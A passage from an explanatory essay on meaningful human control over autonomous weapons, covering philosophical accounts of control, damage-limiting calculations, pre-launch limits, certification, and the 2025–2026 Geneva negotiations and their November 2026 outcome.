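The conclusion doesn't show that every weapon nobody can stop is unacceptable, because something else may justify using it. For example, a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship, far out at sea, has little chance of hitting a civilian. The conclusion also doesn't show that people are dispensable, because an operator who can do nothing in the last ten seconds may have made very good decisions in the hour before launch.

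### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Diplomats adopted it partly because it was vague enough for governments with different aims to accept. Philosophers and lawyers have since tried to make it more precise.

#### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people can control a machine without steering or even watching it. Their account sets two conditions for such control and adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons in the right way.

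- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. For example, a commander's reason for attacking a soldier ends when the soldier surrenders, so the attack should end too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is able to do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

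On this account, a person at a console may add nothing, because an operator who approves whatever the screen shows does not make the system more responsive to surrenders or passing civilians. If their maker described them accurately, the "Terminator" drones near Bakhmut would fail the tracking condition, because nothing a soldier did could have changed the attack. The people who launched them might still meet the tracing condition.

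But these conditions are hard to turn into a test. The account doesn't specify how many reasons a weapon has to respond to, or how reliably. Unforeseen events are especially difficult because engineers cannot program a response to a fact they never thought of. A general-purpose AI system might recognise some such facts, but its users would need grounds for trusting it in situations they have not tested. Otherwise a person has to handle those situations, and the account then depends on the operator's competence after all.

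#### Control that varies with the weapon

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini reject a single standard of human control for every weapon. They argue that people should always keep three jobs: acting as a fail-safe when the machine is about to make a mistake, answering for what it does, and making the moral decision to use lethal force. How much control these jobs require depends on the weapon and how it is used.

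A gun that shoots down incoming shells needs less human control than a munition that searches for targets for hours. Israel's Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars to attack, and civilians may come near a radar in that time. Because nobody can fully predict how such weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default require a high level of human control over choosing and attacking targets. States could lower that level only by international agreement, for a specific weapon and use.

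This default puts the burden of proof on those who want less control, which seems right given how little anyone knows about unforeseen failures. It also lets defensive guns qualify for an exception. Its weakness is that it relies on the operator as a fail-safe, a job that laboratory participants and air defence crews have often done badly, even when the decision was formally theirs. It therefore needs a standard for the operator's time and information as well as for their powers.

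#### Supervisors who absorb the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a supervisor who has little real control but can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators who had received poor information from the machines.

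The Patriot director whom an Army board wanted reprimanded after the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 fits this description fairly well.

People can also use Elish's idea to excuse operators too readily. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had left her alone with a dull monitoring task and switched off the car maker's emergency braking. But she had been looking at a phone, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The captain of the Gettysburg likewise had evidence that the jets were friendly.

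If another competent person in the same position would have done no better, punishing the supervisor makes nobody safer and may delay a repair because the case appears closed. A law that requires a supervisor for every weapon, regardless of what the supervisor can do, would put more people in that position. It would also suit manufacturers and ministries, because they could blame the supervisor.

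### Damage done before control is regained

Another way to judge a weapon is by how much harm it can do before the operator can intervene. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this its "damage potential". It depends on how dangerous the task is in that place and how long it takes for the operator to correct the weapon or for the weapon to finish its task. Scharre leaves aside the law and ethics of such weapons, assumes that they work properly most of the time, and examines what happens when they don't.

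In his account, effective control requires an operator to predict how the system will behave where it is used, including when it will fail, and to be able to correct it when it fails. Each ability can partly substitute for the other, so a commander who cannot correct a weapon after launch needs to predict its behaviour very well.

If a fault makes every attack wrong, the expected damage is

wrong attacks = number of weapons × delay / time between attacks.

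Suppose ten weapons each attack every two minutes, and the operator needs five minutes to regain control. In that time, they make 10 × 5/2 = 25 wrong attacks. Halving the delay might take years of training and new equipment, and would still leave 12 or 13 wrong attacks.

Suppose a group of ten weapons makes five attacks a minute, but may make only five before a person has to renew the group's approval. The group stops after five attacks however long the operator takes to respond, so the cap limits attacks as much as an operator who could regain control within one minute would.

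A shared cap requires the weapons to keep a common count, which jamming can prevent. The commander could instead allow five of the weapons one attack each and hold the others back. The cap also slows correct attacks. A group facing 40 real targets needs eight minutes to attack them without a cap, but 15 minutes with a cap of five and a minute for each renewal.

Scharre regards approval of every attack as a natural fail-safe, because the machine stops after each one until a person approves the next. This limits the damage only if the person can tell that the last attack was wrong. The Gettysburg's crew did not realise that theirs was wrong before they fired again. An operator who renews a cap of five without seeing what the weapons hit also can't tell whether the earlier attacks were wrong.

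He is most concerned about a fault that every weapon of one type shares. Hacking, enemy deception or an ordinary software error could then make many of them attack friendly forces at once. Limits on individual weapons help less in that case, because a thousand weapons allowed five attacks each can still make 5,000 wrong attacks. An army would have to limit the whole group, or release a few weapons first and check the results.

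### Better live supervision

The most direct response to the evidence is to make operators better at stepping in. Earlier experience supports displays that show trends, audible alarms, unannounced faults in training and fewer weapons per operator, among other measures.

Designers can also plan how people rejoin the decision-making, so that they don't have to take over abruptly. A weapon can alert an operator that it needs help when its confidence drops, as Waymo's cars do. A commander can switch a group from automatic attack to individual approval when friendly aircraft appear. A drone can fly to a hold point, circle, and attack only after someone has looked at the current picture and confirmed the target. If the operator does nothing, the drone keeps circling instead of attacking. The hold point also gives the operator notice that a decision is coming.

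Jamming makes hold points much less useful. In the earlier example, the pilot is 10 km from the target, and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter sits beside the target. The jamming is then as strong as the pilot's signal 5 km from the target, so a hold point with a reasonably clear link would have to be at least that far away. From 5 km, a drone flying at 25 m/s needs more than three minutes to reach the target, and the pilot could hardly have identified a vehicle from that distance. A fibre-optic cable avoids the problem if it is long enough.

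Requests for help have the same weaknesses here as in driverless taxis. A system can make a mistake with high confidence and so send no request, or many systems can send requests at once and leave operators with a queue. Replying by radio can also help an enemy find the operator.

Scharre still prefers to combine people with automation wherever possible, because people can act outside the machine's instructions when a situation is new. This is a good reason to invest in human supervision for slow engagements with a dependable communications link. Critics of supervision, including Bainbridge, would answer that no amount of support lets a person react in time to a failure that unfolds in seconds.

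#### When waiting for approval costs lives

Military planners have a stronger objection to human approval, which is that the delay can get people killed. Suppose 12 missiles approach a ship, its crew has 30 seconds to engage them, and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The officer has time to approve only six shots. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of success, an average of 6.6 missiles get through. In automatic mode, the ship engages all 12, and an average of 1.2 get through.

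In 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx gun was in standby. The ship's structure may have blocked the gun's view of the missiles, so the gun might not have stopped them even if the crew had activated it. But the case shows that a crew's failure to act can be as deadly as a mistaken launch.

An officer can also approve firing on the whole raid with one decision, by switching to automatic mode for the next few minutes. This keeps a person's judgement at the point where there is time for it. It works well if the crew switches back afterwards and knows which friendly aircraft are nearby, the sort of knowledge the Patriot and Gettysburg crews lacked.

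For weapons that search for targets, the usual harm from delay is a missed attack. People can die as a result, for example if a gun that would have been destroyed shells a town the next morning. A fair comparison would count both the missed attacks and the wrong attacks that approval prevents, but nobody has published figures for both.

Machines may have one advantage in slower engagements. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that they could follow more cautious rules than frightened soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado fired partly to save their own lives, whereas a battery without a crew could have waited for the track to become clearer. But an army might not program it to wait, because the radar is valuable and the troops behind it would still be in danger.

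### Limits set before launch

If nobody can reliably correct a weapon in flight, people can restrict what it can do before they launch it. A group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting possible international rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems ("LAWS"). Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommends limits on what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times.

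These limits depend on the machine to different degrees.

| Limit | What the weapon has to get right | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | The time | Civilians arrive before the time runs out |
| Number of attacks | A count of its own attacks | The permitted attacks are all wrong |
| Area | Its position | False satellite signals lead it elsewhere |
| Type of target | What it is looking at | It mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle |

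Limits on how long a weapon can operate and how many times it can attack still work in unforeseen situations, even if the software has completely misread the scene. They don't prevent the first mistake, but they stop it from repeating indefinitely. A limit on target types fails in the same situations as the weapon's recognition software, so it is the weakest protection against a surprise.

The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is to encounter something its software would mistake for a target. Suppose civilian vehicles that the software would misidentify this way enter the area at random times, on average one every two hours. The chance that at least one enters is 22% (1 − e^−0.25) during a 30-minute search and about 99% during a nine-hour search. The commander's knowledge of the area also gets older as the search continues.

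In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended two further restrictions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a farmhouse is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it in a way that matters to the fighting. That depends on what people are doing there at the time, and a weapon is likely to get this sort of judgement wrong after its link fails.

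The proposed ban on targeting people would rule out weapons like the Bakhmut quadcopters. The restriction to objects that are military by nature would rule out searching for propane tanks at petrol stations, as in Zaporizhzhia. Neither rule would protect someone standing next to a battle tank, or a tank crew trying to surrender.

Armies have practical objections to strict limits on where and how often a weapon may attack. A target can drive out of the permitted area, and an enemy who learns that a group of weapons may make only five attacks can put out five decoys. Setting the limits also requires recent information about the area, which a unit under attack may not have. Strict limits also only move human judgement to before launch, when the commander has more time but knows less about what the weapon will find, and a commander who misjudges the area will misjudge the limits too.

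Even so, pre-launch limits address unforeseen events better than most forms of live supervision. The December 2025 draft is even stricter in one respect, because it would prohibit using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. A weapon that nobody can stop would then need limits tight enough to meet that requirement on their own.

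### Certifying the machine, or relying on human command

A third response is to stop relying on the operator as the main safeguard. One version is to certify the machine, much as regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If tests show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than trained people doing the same task, its supporters can argue that a supervisor would only make its performance worse.

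The tests would have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Simulations can supply that many, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Scharre doubts that anyone can check a complex system in every condition, because its parts can interact with each other and their surroundings in too many ways. In Ukraine, jamming and decoys change so quickly that a certificate could be out of date before the weapons reached the front.

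Certification is more convincing for a narrow task in a stable setting, such as a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water. It also addresses whether the machine interprets its surroundings correctly, which human approval doesn't. Armies should want that evidence even for weapons that a person supervises.

The other version replaces "human control" with "human command". On this view, a commander controls soldiers by giving them a task, limits and a purpose rather than directing each shot, and could control machines the same way. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposed in 2023 that commanders write "advance control directives". She took the idea from medicine, where patients record in advance which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would consider the legal and moral questions without time pressure, and authorise the weapon to act later at a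 speed no person could follow.

This does well on the tracing condition because a named person made a considered decision. It does less well on tracking, because a munition without a communications link has nobody to interpret its instructions when the situation changes. Patients cannot foresee everything either, but a doctor at the bedside can consider what they would have wanted. Similarly, a soldier can stop and question an order that no longer makes sense.

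Human command also requires commanders to know what the weapon will do. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected when the Geneva drafters removed a passage requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Without something like that passage, a commander could become Elish's crumple zone, just as a lower-ranking operator can, and have to answer for effects that nobody could predict.

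### What the Geneva drafts require

The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked the experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be a treaty.

The December 2025 draft does not clearly require that a person be able to intervene. It recommends that states ensure a weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has some way of destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. The words "and/or" mean that a timer inside the weapon would be enough. This is defensible, since a timer can be more dependable than a distant operator. But a state that relies on an operator does not have to show that the operator would be quick enough. The draft does not define "timely", and the whole provision is something states "should" do.

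The draft also recommends training, understandable interfaces, measures against automation bias and tests with realistic simulations. These could produce the missing evidence, but the tests are meant to establish the weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects. As with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a state could carry them out without putting an operator in an unexpected situation. A requirement to measure how often operators stop a failing weapon in time would fit easily alongside these tests.

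The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In the last days of the talks, its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, explained several changes that made the text easier to accept. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, he reworded one paragraph, apparently the one on what weapons can and cannot do, because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". Under the new wording, states would ensure only that something can be understood. The difference is considerable for a supervisor, because a manual can be understandable even if the supervisor has never read it.

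He also dropped a paragraph on making weapons that cannot comply with the law. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

The wording on people also changed. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final session, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment", which makes it less obvious who exercises the control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey interpreted the phrase much more loosely, in a way that is close to human command. Its representative said the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

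#### Which weapons the rules would cover

The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target and causing death without intervention by a person operating it. In den Bosch stressed before the report's adoption that a system's purpose and primary function don't matter. On a plain reading, this description covers a Patriot battery with an automatic mode even if an operator is watching. That is sensible, because otherwise a state could exempt a weapon from the rules by assigning it a nominal supervisor.

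He also distinguished between a particular formation that people have selected and a category of objects from which the weapon selects its own targets. A drone sent to hit whichever propane tanks it finds is an example of the second case, so it isn't excluded just because people chose the category.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the definition is broad enough to cover networks. One sensor may detect a target, a separate program may check it and a launcher elsewhere may fire, and the combination can change between attacks. Sari is concerned with which parts states would have to review for legality, but a changing network also makes it hard to identify who is supposed to intervene. The officer at the launcher can stop one shot but cannot necessarily correct the program that chose the target.

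### States' positions and the November 2026 outcome

Support for using the experts' text as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Many supporters had wanted more. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was enough to start negotiating. The organisation had also asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control.

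Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the United States and Russia oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient. They have a point, because the law of war already applies to every weapon. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which neither Turkey nor the United States has joined, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But that duty assumes that someone can see the target and call off the attack. If a drone has lost its link, its operator can do neither. Treaty supporters want new rules partly to close gaps like this one.

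The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued again that existing law was adequate. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

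A large majority is not enough under the consensus rule, and the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The decision on whether the instrument will be binding will wait until they have finished.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". It goes further than the earlier mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. Campaigners said the compromise would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies can meanwhile keep fielding such weapons under their national policies.
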